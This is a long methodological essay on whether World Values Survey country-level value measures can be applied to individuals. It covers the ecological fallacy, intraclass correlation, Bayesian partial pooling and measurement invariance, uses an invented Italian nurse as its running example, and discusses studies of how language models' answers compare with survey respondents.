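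Adding five answers together helps somewhat. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a set of questions holds together, gives the share of variance in the total that comes from what the questions have in common:

alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r)

Alpha is about 0.56 when r is 0.2 and about 0.89 when r is 0.63. Caterina's self-expression score is therefore probably better than a sum of unrelated answers, but nearly half of the variation in Italians' scores would come from peculiarities of single questions. Psychologists would normally want a considerably higher alpha before using a score to make decisions about one person.

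These estimates are rough because they combine analyses of different waves and assume that all pairs of questions on an axis correlate equally. The figures must also differ between countries, and questions that correlate tolerably well in Italy could be almost unrelated in Nigeria. Anyone with the WVS data file could calculate the real figures by subtracting each country's average from its respondents' answers and rerunning the analysis. A developer who wants to score individual users should do at least that.

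### Do other value frameworks have the same problem?

Hofstede's dimensions are a more severe case, as Hofstede himself insisted. He had more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. In *The concept of culture*, he recalls that he was trained as a psychologist and at first tried to analyse the answers across individuals. After a long struggle, he had found no clear pattern between people, but the answers made much more sense when he compared country averages. He chose his dimensions because they appeared in that comparison.

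In 2011 Hofstede complained to a management journal about an article by Laura Ann Migliore, which had related personality traits to his cultural dimensions in samples from the United States and India. His letter appears with several replies in *Hofstede and Migliore*, by Chudzikowski, Fink and Mayrhofer (2011). Hofstede wrote that his dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals" and cannot predict how one person will differ from another, because answers to the questions behind them do not correlate meaningfully across individuals. He also objected that Migliore's 216 participants gave her only two cases for a comparison of cultures, one for each country.

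Migliore accepted Hofstede's principle but thought he had put it too absolutely. In her view, the dimensions describe how individuals see their own motivations, and these perceptions are rooted in national culture. Chudzikowski and colleagues, who edited the issue, also thought he went too far. They argued that if the correlations Hofstede found between personality and culture at the national level were causal, one would expect some correlation among individuals too, especially since people acquire both in childhood. They pointed out that Migliore had found some small but significant correlations.

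The editors' argument gives a reason to look for a link between individuals, but it can't establish one because it starts from a correlation between nations. Migliore's correlations are better evidence because they come from people. But a correlation calculated over Americans and Indians together would include the difference between the two national averages, which we need to remove according to Robinson's equation. The editors also agreed with Hofstede in advising scholars not to apply published country scores to organisations, professions or other smaller groups.

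According to *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014), GLOBE, a later model of national cultures, has the same problem as Hofstede's framework. In both models, scales that correlate across nations do not correlate in the same way across individuals or organisations.

*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010) reports this problem in psychological measures too. Cultural psychologists often contrast independence with interdependence, which means seeing oneself as bound up with other people. Together, several measures of this contrast distinguished groups, but the correlations between the measures among individuals were negligible. A person who looked interdependent on one measure was hardly more likely to look interdependent on another. Measures of cognitive style gave similar results. The researchers conclude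 that a construct that distinguishes groups need not be a valid measure of individual differences.

Schwartz's values show a closer match between individuals and countries. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010) used data from 53 and 66 countries to compare a map of values based on individuals with one based on country averages. They made the maps with multidimensional scaling, which places values with similar ratings close together. They then applied Procrustes analysis, which rotates and resizes the maps to fit each other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The two structures were substantially similar, though not identical. Some of the mismatch came from the limited number of countries, and some from particular items that had different positions at the two levels.

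Patterns between countries therefore sometimes hold between people. One likely reason is that Schwartz's theory starts from goals that compete within a person's life, such as security and excitement, whereas Hofstede's dimensions come from comparing countries. But Procrustes analysis resizes the maps, so two maps can match even if all the correlations are much weaker at one level than at the other. This may be true of the ten map questions, which form broadly the same groups among individuals as among countries, but with much weaker correlations within each group.

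### Can an index be valid for societies and not for people?

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart have a reply to all this, which is that weak correlations among individuals don't matter. They make the case with emancipative values, an index that Welzel developed as a successor to self-expression values. Welzel (2014), in *Freedom Rising*, builds it from twelve items in four groups:

- autonomy, or wanting children to learn independence and imagination and not obedience
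- equality, or support for women's access to education, jobs and political power
- choice, or acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- voice, or giving priority to free speech and people's say in politics

Critics had tested indices like this one against three common requirements: the items should all reflect a single dimension, the pattern among individuals should be the same in every country, and the pattern among country averages should match the pattern among individuals. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart reject two assumptions behind these requirements.

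Welzel and Inglehart reject two assumptions. The first is that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among averages. They hold that patterns among averages exist in their own right. The second is that a measure is valid only if its items correlate with one another. They argue that the main test of validity should be how the measure relates to other variables, because those links show its contact with reality. They give emancipative values as an example of a construct that can "entirely lack convergence at the individual level" and still have powerful links to other variables when societies are compared.

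In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel later gave two reasons why this is possible. The first is that averaging removes random error, which is common in individual answers. The second is what he calls compositional substitutability: two countries can reach the same total through different mixtures of answers, and if the same total has the same consequences, the mixtures are substitutes for each other. He therefore wants researchers to treat measures as equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes.

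In a formative measure, the parts make up the thing being measured. Household wealth is an example. A family with 300,000 euros in a flat is as wealthy as one with 300,000 euros in shares, and a bank might lend both the same amount. Total wealth is a sensible measure even if owning a flat and owning shares don't correlate at all. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, notes that formative measures do not require strong correlations between items, so the conventional statistical tests cannot judge their quality.

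Maksim Rudnev, who had tried to test the self-expression index across countries, objects in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that this logic lets a researcher decide that a concept exists and then blame the population if the answers don't fit. He also doubts that strong links to other variables prove much, because an index can predict many things and still measure something other than what it is named for. And he asks how valuing children's independence could make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A middling score could mean tolerance, or independence, or a moderate amount of both. Welzel calls the first objection absurd, because by the same reasoning medicine could not define health. The argument continued until 2023, by which time it was mainly about whether such indices are comparable across countries.

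The defence is reasonable for comparing societies. If countries' averages on the index are strongly related to, say, how democratic the countries are, a political scientist has learned something even if the twelve items hardly correlate among citizens within each country. But a developer can't use this to justify scoring Caterina, because the outcomes that support the index are characteristics of countries. The link between country averages and such an outcome is itself a between-country correlation, so Robinson's equation applies to it too.

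Substitutability also has to be shown again for individuals. Suppose each person's score is the average of the four groups, each scored from 0 to 1. Caterina gets 1 for equality and choice and 0 for autonomy and voice, and a colleague of hers gets the reverse, so both score 0.5. If they each asked an assistant about divorce, they would probably want different conversations, but the shared score leaves out the answers that distinguish them. The two may be interchangeable for some other purpose, as the two families are to the bank. To show this by Welzel's own criterion, someone would have to measure what individual users want and find that people with the same score want the same thing, whichever answers produced it.

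Random error is a bigger problem for scoring individuals than for scoring countries. If answers on a ten-point scale are typically off by 2 points, the average of 1,200 independent answers is off by only about 0.06, which barely affects the country's position. But a single answer, such as Caterina's, is still typically off by 2 points. Suppose random error were the only reason two questions correlate at 0.63 between countries and at 0.2 within them. Each answer's reliability, the share of its variance that isn't error, would then be 0.2 / 0.63, or about 32 percent. About two thirds of the variation in Italians' answers to a single question would be noise, and Caterina might answer quite differently next week.

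Error may not be the whole explanation, because averaging also removes real differences between people that have nothing to do with the axis. For example, one Italian signs a petition because the local hospital is closing, while another has never been asked to sign one. A country's circumstances can also change several averages at once. Prosperity might make people happier and also fund the organisations that collect signatures, even if happier people are no more willing to sign.

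What a developer should do depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is random error, asking Caterina more questions about each attitude could make her score more accurate. If the attitudes are really separate, more questions will only confirm that, and the developer should keep the answers apart instead of adding them up. Asking the same people the same questions a few weeks apart would help distinguish the two cases, because random error changes between interviews while settled attitudes mostly stay the same.

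Country-level patterns may still help us understand individuals. Smith and Bond (2019) argue in *Cultures and Persons* that describing cultural differences can help to explain and predict how individuals differ, because people grow up among particular norms and institutions. For instance, Italy's average might give some indication of what Caterina's parents and neighbours expect of her. She might go along with those expectations or resent them.

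### From differences between people to one person

So far we have compared Caterina with other people on one question or axis at a time. But her own values can conflict, and which one she puts first matters for the advice she gets.

Averages can erase people's priorities. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) criticise the usual way of measuring cultural values because it relies on a fictitious middle person. They argue that averaging makes sense if people in a country have similar profiles, but researchers do not usually check this. Their alternative defines types of people by how theory predicts they will rank Schwartz's ten values. For example, someone who puts stimulation first should rank hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. Witte and colleagues assign each respondent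 to the type whose ranking correlates best with the respondent's own, provided the correlation is at least 0.5, and then describe a country by how common each type is.

In their predicted rankings of ten values, the ranking for people who put conformity first correlates at −0.94 with the ranking for people who put stimulation first. If a country consisted of equal numbers of both, each value would have an average rank between 5 and 6.25. The average ranking would therefore show almost no priorities, even though every citizen had strong ones.

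The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that findings about differences between people apply to changes within one person only under strict conditions. He drew on ergodicity, a concept from physics. A process is ergodic if observing many cases at one moment gives the same statistics as observing a single case for a long time. For people, this requires that everyone follows the same pattern of change and that the pattern stays constant, with no lasting shifts in a person's average or in how strongly their attitudes are connected. Molenaar thought that psychological processes seldom meet these conditions, because people differ from one another and develop over time.

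In an invented example, Caterina and two other nurses each rate their happiness and their trust in people from 1 to 10 on three occasions.

| Person | Happiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Caterina | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Giulia | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Marco | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 6 |

Nurses who are happier on average are also more trusting on average, and these averages correlate perfectly, but each nurse becomes less trusting as he or she becomes happier, so the correlation within every person is −1. Robinson's equation also applies here, with people in the place of countries and occasions in the place of people. The WVS interviews each respondent only once, so its data can't show whether the patterns it finds between people also hold within each person.

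Differences between people are the right thing to study for a first guess about a new user. Patterns within a person matter once an assistant remembers its users and revises its picture of them. Suppose Caterina mentions that she has stopped going to Mass. An assistant that relied on the traditional axis would move her towards the secular end, and might conclude that she has also become less proud of being Italian and more accepting of abortion. But she may have stopped going because the hospital changed her shifts. Even if the attitudes on the axis were perfectly correlated among Italians, they would not necessarily change together within her.

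## How much does a person's country tell you about their values?

If a developer knows only that Caterina lives in Italy, the obvious guess about her values is the Italian average. That guess is good only if people's values differ much less within countries than between them.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between countries, compares these two kinds of difference:

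ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The figure is 0 when all countries have the same average, so knowing where someone lives doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 when everyone in a country gives the same answer. It is also the correlation we should expect between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country.

With an intraclass correlation of 0.12, knowing someone's country helps only a little in guessing their values. If the standard deviation across everyone is 1, country averages have a standard deviation of 0.35, and people within a country have a standard deviation of 0.94. Knowing the country therefore makes the typical error of a guess about 6 percent smaller. Suppose one country's average is one standard deviation (0.35) above that of the average country, and another's is one standard deviation below. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random resident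 of the first country would score higher than a random resident of the second about 70 percent of the time, even though the two countries are far apart on a map of country averages.

*Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculated the figure for 243 variables in Wave 7 of the WVS, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The table gives averages by subject. Twenty judges sorted the questions into subjects, except for trust, which is already a section of the survey.

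| Subject | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Trust | 11% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

The figure was also below 10 percent for questions about the qualities children should learn. Even for the subjects at the top of the table, answers varied more within countries than between them.

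The cultural map combines questions from both ends of this range. Italy's average should be a fairly good guide to how important God is to Caterina, but a much weaker guide to whether she trusts strangers or wants children to be obedient. A developer who looks up only Italy's position on an axis can't tell which of these answers the average predicts better.

The figures also depend on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added European data, bringing the total to 88 countries, the new results correlated with the old ones at only 0.60. For the same reason, a figure from a worldwide sample probably exaggerates how well country distinguishes an Italian from a Spaniard.

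Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, had already looked for shared national values in three datasets, which covered 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 WVS respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that compatriots share and that sets them apart from others. They also ruled out that the result arose because people rate themselves against their compatriots or because people in different countries use the answer scale differently. Religion again stood out, since Palikot and colleagues cite a figure of about 25 percent for devoutness from this work.

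An intraclass correlation can be low because people in every country largely agree. Fischer and Schwartz found that people everywhere attach high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence, so knowing someone's country adds little. Similarly, a developer can assume that family matters to Caterina without knowing that she is Italian, because nearly everyone in the WVS says it does. On a divisive question, the correlation is low because Italians disagree with each other almost as much as people worldwide do, so any guess about her view is likely to be bad.

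People who agree on an abstract value could still mean different things by it. For example, security might suggest a permanent contract in one country and a locked gate in another. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* collected the examples that people spontaneously attach to values and found that, in most cases, these also varied more within countries than between them.

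### The case for nations

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On “Nationology”* that culture is by definition collective, so it makes no sense to judge it by differences between individuals. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws its members towards a central tendency. Using WVS data, they show that individuals' values form concentric circles around their nation's centre, and that nations account for most of the variation in average answers by town or region. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups add a negligible amount to what nations explain.

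The concentric circles are weak evidence because any group of people will cluster around its own average, even if it overlaps almost completely with a neighboring group.

The result for towns is more impressive, but averaging would produce something like it even if countries mattered little to individuals. Suppose that 15 percent of the variance in an attitude lies between countries, 5 percent between towns in the same country, and 80 percent between people in the same town. If we average fifty people in each town, the last part shrinks to 80/50, or 1.6, and the other two stay as they were. The countries' share of what remains is

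15 / (15 + 5 + 1.6) ≈ 69 percent

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Fischer and Schwartz measure how much people differ, while Akaliyski and colleagues measure how much places differ after averaging has cancelled out most of the differences between people. The first finding is the relevant one for guessing what an individual such as Caterina thinks.

Akaliyski and colleagues do have a good point that random error inflates the variance within countries, which makes published intraclass correlations too low as a description of people's lasting values. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* gives a rough idea of how much too low. It uses 11 years of repeated interviews with 10,860 people. Between 45 and 59 percent of the variance in their value scores was between people, and the rest was within the same person over time.

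Suppose, then, that half the variation among compatriots on trust is temporary. Of a total variance of 1, countries account for 0.11, lasting differences between compatriots for 0.445, and noise for the other 0.445. If we leave out the noise, the intraclass correlation is

0.11 / (0.11 + 0.445) ≈ 0.20

This nearly doubles the published figure but still leaves four fifths of the lasting differences within countries. The correction could be larger, because a single question about trust is probably noisier than a value score built from several answers. It could be smaller, because some of the Dutch respondents must have really changed their minds over 11 years.

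But Akaliyski and colleagues also want to average away what they call arbitrary individual variation. This may be reasonable for a theory of national culture, but an assistant needs information about how Caterina differs from other Italians. All four scholars later co-wrote *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2024) with Minkov, Vignoles and others, which treats the study of societies and the study of individual minds across cultures as separate traditions with very different principles and goals.

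### Country and agreement with a model

Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, examined in August 2026 how well country predicts whether a person agrees with a chatbot. They put value questions from Round 11 of the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times and took each model's most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of all 50,116 respondents. For a person p, a model m and a question with R answer options, the score is

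agreement = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

If there are five options and Caterina picks the second while the model picks the fourth, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Each person's overall score for a model is the average over the questions that every model answered.

Wightman and colleagues predicted these scores from country, from 15 socio-demographic variables, and from both together. Some of the 15 are background facts, such as gender, generation, education, income, occupation and immigration background. Others, such as religiosity and interest in politics, are close to being attitudes themselves. To avoid overstating the models' accuracy, the researchers tested each model on respondents whose data they had not used to fit it.

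| What the prediction uses | Variance in agreement explained |
|---|---|
| Country | 7.3% for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 15–22% for the other eight models |
| 15 socio-demographic variables | At most about as much as country |
| Both | From 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

Country and background each add information about a person's values. Average agreement with the models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap between groups defined by a single socio-demographic variable was smaller, at 0.051, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also tended to agree more with the models.

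The researchers tested whether countries differ only because they have different kinds of residents. They gave extra weight to respondents who were typical of the whole sample but unusual for their own country, until the countries had roughly similar mixes of residents. The country averages stayed almost as far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, their standard deviation fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The reweighting did not fully even out religious denomination, so religion could still account for a little of the remaining differences.

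These percentages describe people's agreement with a model and don't directly measure their values. If a model picks 3 on a five-point question, a person who picks 1 and a person who picks 5 both score 0.6, even though their answers are at opposite ends of the scale. If every Swede picked 1 and every Bulgarian picked 5, country would determine people's answers perfectly but explain none of the variation in their agreement with that model. Something like this may be why country explains so little for Mistral Large, which tends to choose the middle of the scale. There is also a bias in the other direction, because averaging over dozens of questions removes much of the noise in single answers, so country may explain more of the overall score than it would for a typical question. The 15 to 22 percent is therefore not an intraclass correlation for values.

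How much country explained depended heavily on the questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country explained far less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the socio-demographic variables. The full set also includes questions about European unification, climate change, trust in the European Parliament and adoption by same-sex couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that such questions may reflect a country's political climate and media as much as anything else. The result fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that basic values differ little between countries. Italy's average might therefore help an assistant guess what Caterina thinks of the European Union, but her decision about Rotterdam depends more on priorities such as security and independence.

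Country and 15 other facts about a person explained less than half of the variance for every model. They still explained much more than country alone, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues claim that socio-demographic groups add almost nothing beyond nation. These findings don't refute each other, because the two studies predict different things.

### Do compatriots share a consensus?

Another way to study a country's values is to ask whether its people share a view at all. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) does this using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method treats each respondent as an informant about a shared culture whose contents the researcher doesn't know in advance.

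The calculation starts by correlating every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. If there is one shared view, a single underlying factor will account for much of the agreement, and the share of variance that it explains measures how strong the consensus is. Each respondent gets a "competence" score c, which is higher the more closely their answers follow that factor. The consensus answer to a question is then the average of people's answers weighted by competence:

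consensus = Σ(c × answer) / Σc

Suppose two of Caterina's colleagues answer 4 and have competence scores of 0.9, while she answers 1 and has a score of 0.2. The ordinary average is 3, but the consensus is (3.6 + 3.6 + 0.2) / 2.0 = 3.7, which rounds to 4. Weighting answers this way makes sense if the aim is to find out which values Italians share. It is odd if the assistant is supposed to help Caterina, because the more unusual her values are, the less they count. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that a high score means only that someone is close to the majority pattern.

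They applied the method to WVS answers on 12 subjects in ten countries. Five countries were ethnically fairly uniform (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five were more mixed (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They also had ten language models answer for each country with six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country to compare with the human ones. The table shows four of the subjects. "Match" is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer was the same as the human one. "Excess agreement" is the share of variance that the main factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among people.

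| Subject | Match, mixed countries | Match, uniform countries | Excess agreement, mixed | Excess agreement, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

The models agreed with each other more than people did on 10 of the 12 subjects in the mixed countries and on 8 in the uniform ones. On religion and corruption, they usually matched the human consensus but agreed on it more than people did. On science and technology, they agreed on answers that differed from the human consensus. On happiness, they agreed less than people did, especially in the uniform countries.

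Some of this excess may come from the study's design, because the 60 sets of answers are not independent. Each of the ten models supplied six sets, and five of the models belong to the Qwen family. Even so, a developer who asks a model what Italians think should expect the answers to overstate how much Italians agree with each other.

Knowing that Caterina is Italian tells us something about her values only if Italians agree with each other and disagree with other people. If Italians and Peruvians all value honesty highly and rate bribery as never justifiable, both countries have a strong consensus, but knowing which of the two someone comes from doesn't help us predict their answers. The intraclass correlation depends on both agreement within countries and differences between them, while consensus theory applied to one country at a time measures only the agreement.

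### Combining a country average with a person's own answers

An assistant can use the Italian average as its first estimate of Caterina's values and rely on it less as she reveals more about herself. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Let μ be Italy's average on some trait, τ² the variance of the trait among Italians, and σ² the noise variance of a single answer. If Caterina gives n answers with an average of ȳ, the estimate of her position is a mixture:

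estimate = wȳ + (1 − w)μ

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. Her answers contain noise, which has variance σ²/n after averaging, and she may differ from the average Italian, which has variance τ². As these two errors are unrelated, the variance of the total error is

error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

To find the best weight, we set the derivative with respect to w to zero. This gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², and therefore

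w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With this weight, the error variance is (1 − w)τ². Her own answers should get more weight when there are more of them, when they are less noisy, and when Italians differ more from one another.

Suppose a trait has a variance of 1 across the world and an intraclass correlation of 0.12, so the variance within countries, τ², is 0.88. Suppose also that a single answer has a noise variance of 4.

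| Answers from Caterina | Weight on her answers | Error without her country | Error with her country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Knowing one of a person's answers, even a very noisy one, reduces the error in estimating her values more than knowing her country does. After five answers, knowing the country lowers the error by only about 0.02, and after twenty it makes practically no difference. If the Italian average is −0.3 and an Italian user, Caterina, gives a first answer of 2.0, the estimate for her is 0.18 × 2.0 + 0.82 × (−0.3), or about 0.11. The estimate stays much closer to the Italian average than to her answer because one noisy answer doesn't justify a large change. If five of her answers average 1.5, the estimate rises to 0.64.

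We can also express the value of the country as a number of answers. Writing ρ for the intraclass correlation, knowing the country reduces the error as much as this many answers would:

answers = σ²ρ / (1 − ρ)

In the example this is 4 × 0.12 / 0.88, or about half an answer.

The example probably understates the country's influence. With so much noise, an intraclass correlation of 0.12 in the trait would appear as only 0.12 / 5, or 2.4 percent, in people's answers, well below the published averages. The rough figures for trust are more realistic, with an intraclass correlation of 0.20 after removing noise and a noise variance of 0.80 on the same scale. Country alone then reduces the error to 0.80, a single answer alone to 0.44, and the two together to 0.40. Five answers with the country reduce it to 0.13. With these figures, knowing the country is worth only a fifth of an answer, because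 each answer is much more reliable than in the example.

Knowing a person's country could be much more informative if answers are very noisy and still differ considerably between countries. With a noise variance of 4 and a published figure of 11 percent, the underlying intraclass correlation would be 0.55, and knowing the country would be as informative as about five answers. A developer therefore needs to estimate the noise, which requires asking the same people more than once, before deciding how quickly to shift weight from the country average to a user's own answers.

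The answers also have to give separate information about the same trait. Asking Caterina the same question five times adds little new information, and questions about five attitudes that are barely related among Italians don't measure the same trait.

Researchers already use the same principle to predict individual tastes. *Undertone* (2026) describes a system that predicts how much a person will like an image. It starts with a model of the crowd's preferences and relies more on the person's own pattern as they rate more images. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), every method of estimating individual preferences from sparse data pulls each person's estimate towards a shared pattern, by an amount that depends on how much data there is.

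The shared picture can come from something other than a country average. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) starts from a set of imaginary characters and updates the odds that a new user resembles each one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses data from other people to estimate how preferences go together, so one answer also changes the guesses about other questions. Surveys like the WVS could also supply such a starting point, since they record each respondent's age, education and answers to many questions. For Caterina, a first guess based on Italian women with a similar education should usually be better than one based on all Italians, if the sample includes enough such women.

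However, population data is not always the best starting point. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) tested ways to predict which digital cameras people would choose in a survey with 16 choices per person. Estimates from a person's own choices were poor when there were only a few. A starting guess learned from other respondents helped only once there was enough data on each person. With very few choices, a fixed, deliberately vague starting guess did best.

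The average also has to be right for the people who use the assistant. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that pooling is most likely to help when the individual data are noisy and the centre of the group is close to the individual's true position. The WVS is designed to represent all adults in a country, but the people who ask a chatbot for career advice may be younger or better educated than most. Suppose Italian users differ from the Italian average by 0.4 on the trait in the first example. Using that average adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the error before Caterina has answered anything, which is more than the 0.12 that knowing her country removed. The extra error falls to 0.04 after five answers and to under 0.01 after twenty.

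Countries also differ in how much their people disagree. *Worldwide divergence of values* measures disagreement by how far individuals' answers lie from their country's average, and finds that it seems to be growing in some countries and shrinking in others. A single intraclass correlation for the whole world does not capture these differences. The more Italians disagree on a question, the sooner an assistant should stop relying on their average. For example, with a noise variance of 4, Caterina's first answer should get a weight of 0.11 if the variance among Italians is 0.5, and 0.23 if it is 1.2.

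## Do the questions measure the same thing in every country?

Caterina's position on the cultural map is meaningful only if an answer means the same thing in Italy as in Vietnam. If Italians and Vietnamese people with the same values tend to pick different answers, her score will partly reflect how people in her country answer questions.

### How can people with the same values get different scores?

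Survey methodologists usually describe an answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is the value the question is supposed to measure, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose trait is 0, and the error is whatever else affected this person's answer.

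Take the question whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and suppose that the trait is a traditional view of motherhood. The Vietnamese translation is easier to agree with, so the intercept should be higher in Vietnam. Let's say it is 2.7 there and 2.2 in Italy, with a loading of 0.6 in both countries. Caterina and Linh, a nurse in Hanoi, are both half a standard deviation less traditional than average. Leaving out the error, they answer

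Caterina: 2.2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.9

Linh: 2.7 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 2.4

A researcher who used the Italian intercept for both women would put Linh at (2.4 − 2.2) / 0.6, or 0.33, which would make her look more traditional than average. Interviewing more people in Vietnam wouldn't fix the error, because the extra 0.5 is in every Vietnamese answer and so in the average.

Unequal loadings cause a different distortion. If the intercept were 2.2 in both countries but the loading were only 0.3 in Vietnam, traditional Vietnamese people would look less traditional than Italians with the same views, and untraditional Vietnamese people would look more traditional than their Italian counterparts.

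Intercepts can differ even when the translation is perfect. In slides called *Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2015) imagines a southern European who completely disagrees that education matters more for boys and a South-East Asian who merely disagrees. From this one question, we can't tell whether they differ in how much they care about equality or come from places where people differ in how readily they choose extreme answers.

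### Which comparisons does each level of invariance allow?

When a survey asks several questions about the same trait, researchers can check whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across countries. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three increasingly strict levels of invariance.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
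|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things, such as how much it rises with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

In the example with Caterina and Linh, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. A researcher could compare how quickly people become more traditional with age in Italy and Vietnam, but could not tell which country is more traditional. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that when questions offer a few ordered options, scalar invariance is enough for comparing averages of the estimated trait but may not be enough for comparing plain averages of answers.

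To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all countries at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts too. If the fit becomes much worse at some step, they reject that level of invariance. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which is close to 1 for a good model, and the RMSEA, which is close to 0. A widely used rule is to reject a level if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01 and raises the RMSEA by more than 0.015. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* points out that this rule comes from simulations of only two groups and may be too strict for surveys of more than ten countries.

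The tests can only detect a question whose answers don't fit the pattern of answers to the other questions about the same trait. If something other than the trait raised answers in Vietnam to all of these questions in proportion to their loadings, the result would look like a real difference in the trait, and scalar invariance would appear to hold.

Exact equality across dozens of countries is rare, so methodologists have developed more lenient versions. Partial invariance requires only that at least two questions per trait have equal loadings and intercepts. The Bayesian approximate method lets all loadings and intercepts differ slightly from country to country. The researcher sets the permitted variance in advance, and a variance of 0.01 means that about 95 percent of countries should be within 0.2 of the common value. The alignment method searches for a solution in which most loadings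 and intercepts are nearly equal and a few differ greatly, then estimates country averages that allow for the exceptions.

### Do the WVS value measures pass?

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both axes of the cultural map in 2016, together with Welzel's later indices of secular and emancipative values. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov 2018) reports that they used all WVS data from 1981 to 2014 and compared groups of countries that Welzel calls cultural zones. They concluded that the measures are mostly not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies".

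Their test of emancipative values was fairly limited. It covered four of Welzel's ten zones, and Sokolov notes that Spain, Germany and Nigeria each represented a whole zone. It also used only eleven of the twelve questions, and the software could not produce estimates for all 98 countries at once. Rudnev had the same problem with self-expression values, which he attributes to too much difference between countries. He also cites Bomhoff and Gu's 2012 criticism that the questions in the self-expression index do not form a coherent measure in East Asia.

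Sokolov therefore tested emancipative values again in all ten zones. The twelve-question model fitted tolerably when he pooled more than 300,000 people from 99 countries. But when he fitted it to each zone separately, using Wave 6, it did not fit well in any zone. Every zone had at least one question whose loading was below 0.3, not significant, or negative. To get any estimates, he had to drop the question on freedom of speech in five zones and the question on whether men should have priority for scarce jobs in three. The index thus failed even configural invariance.

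The format of the questions explains some of this. The groups of questions on autonomy and voice ask people to pick or rank items from a list, so choosing one item makes them less likely to choose another. Sokolov acknowledges that ordinary factor analysis is not designed for such answers. But the group on gender equality uses agree-or-disagree questions, and it failed too.

Only the group on choice did well, with its three questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Sokolov calls these pro-choice values. Here are the results of the conventional test across the ten zones:

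| What has to be equal | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Only which questions belong together | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Loadings | 0.911 | 0.126 |
| Loadings and intercepts | 0.557 | 0.199 |

The perfect fit in the first row is uninformative because a model with one trait and three questions has enough free parameters to reproduce the correlations exactly. The other two rows clearly fail. With the Bayesian approximate method, however, the three questions passed across the ten zones with a permitted variance of 0.01.

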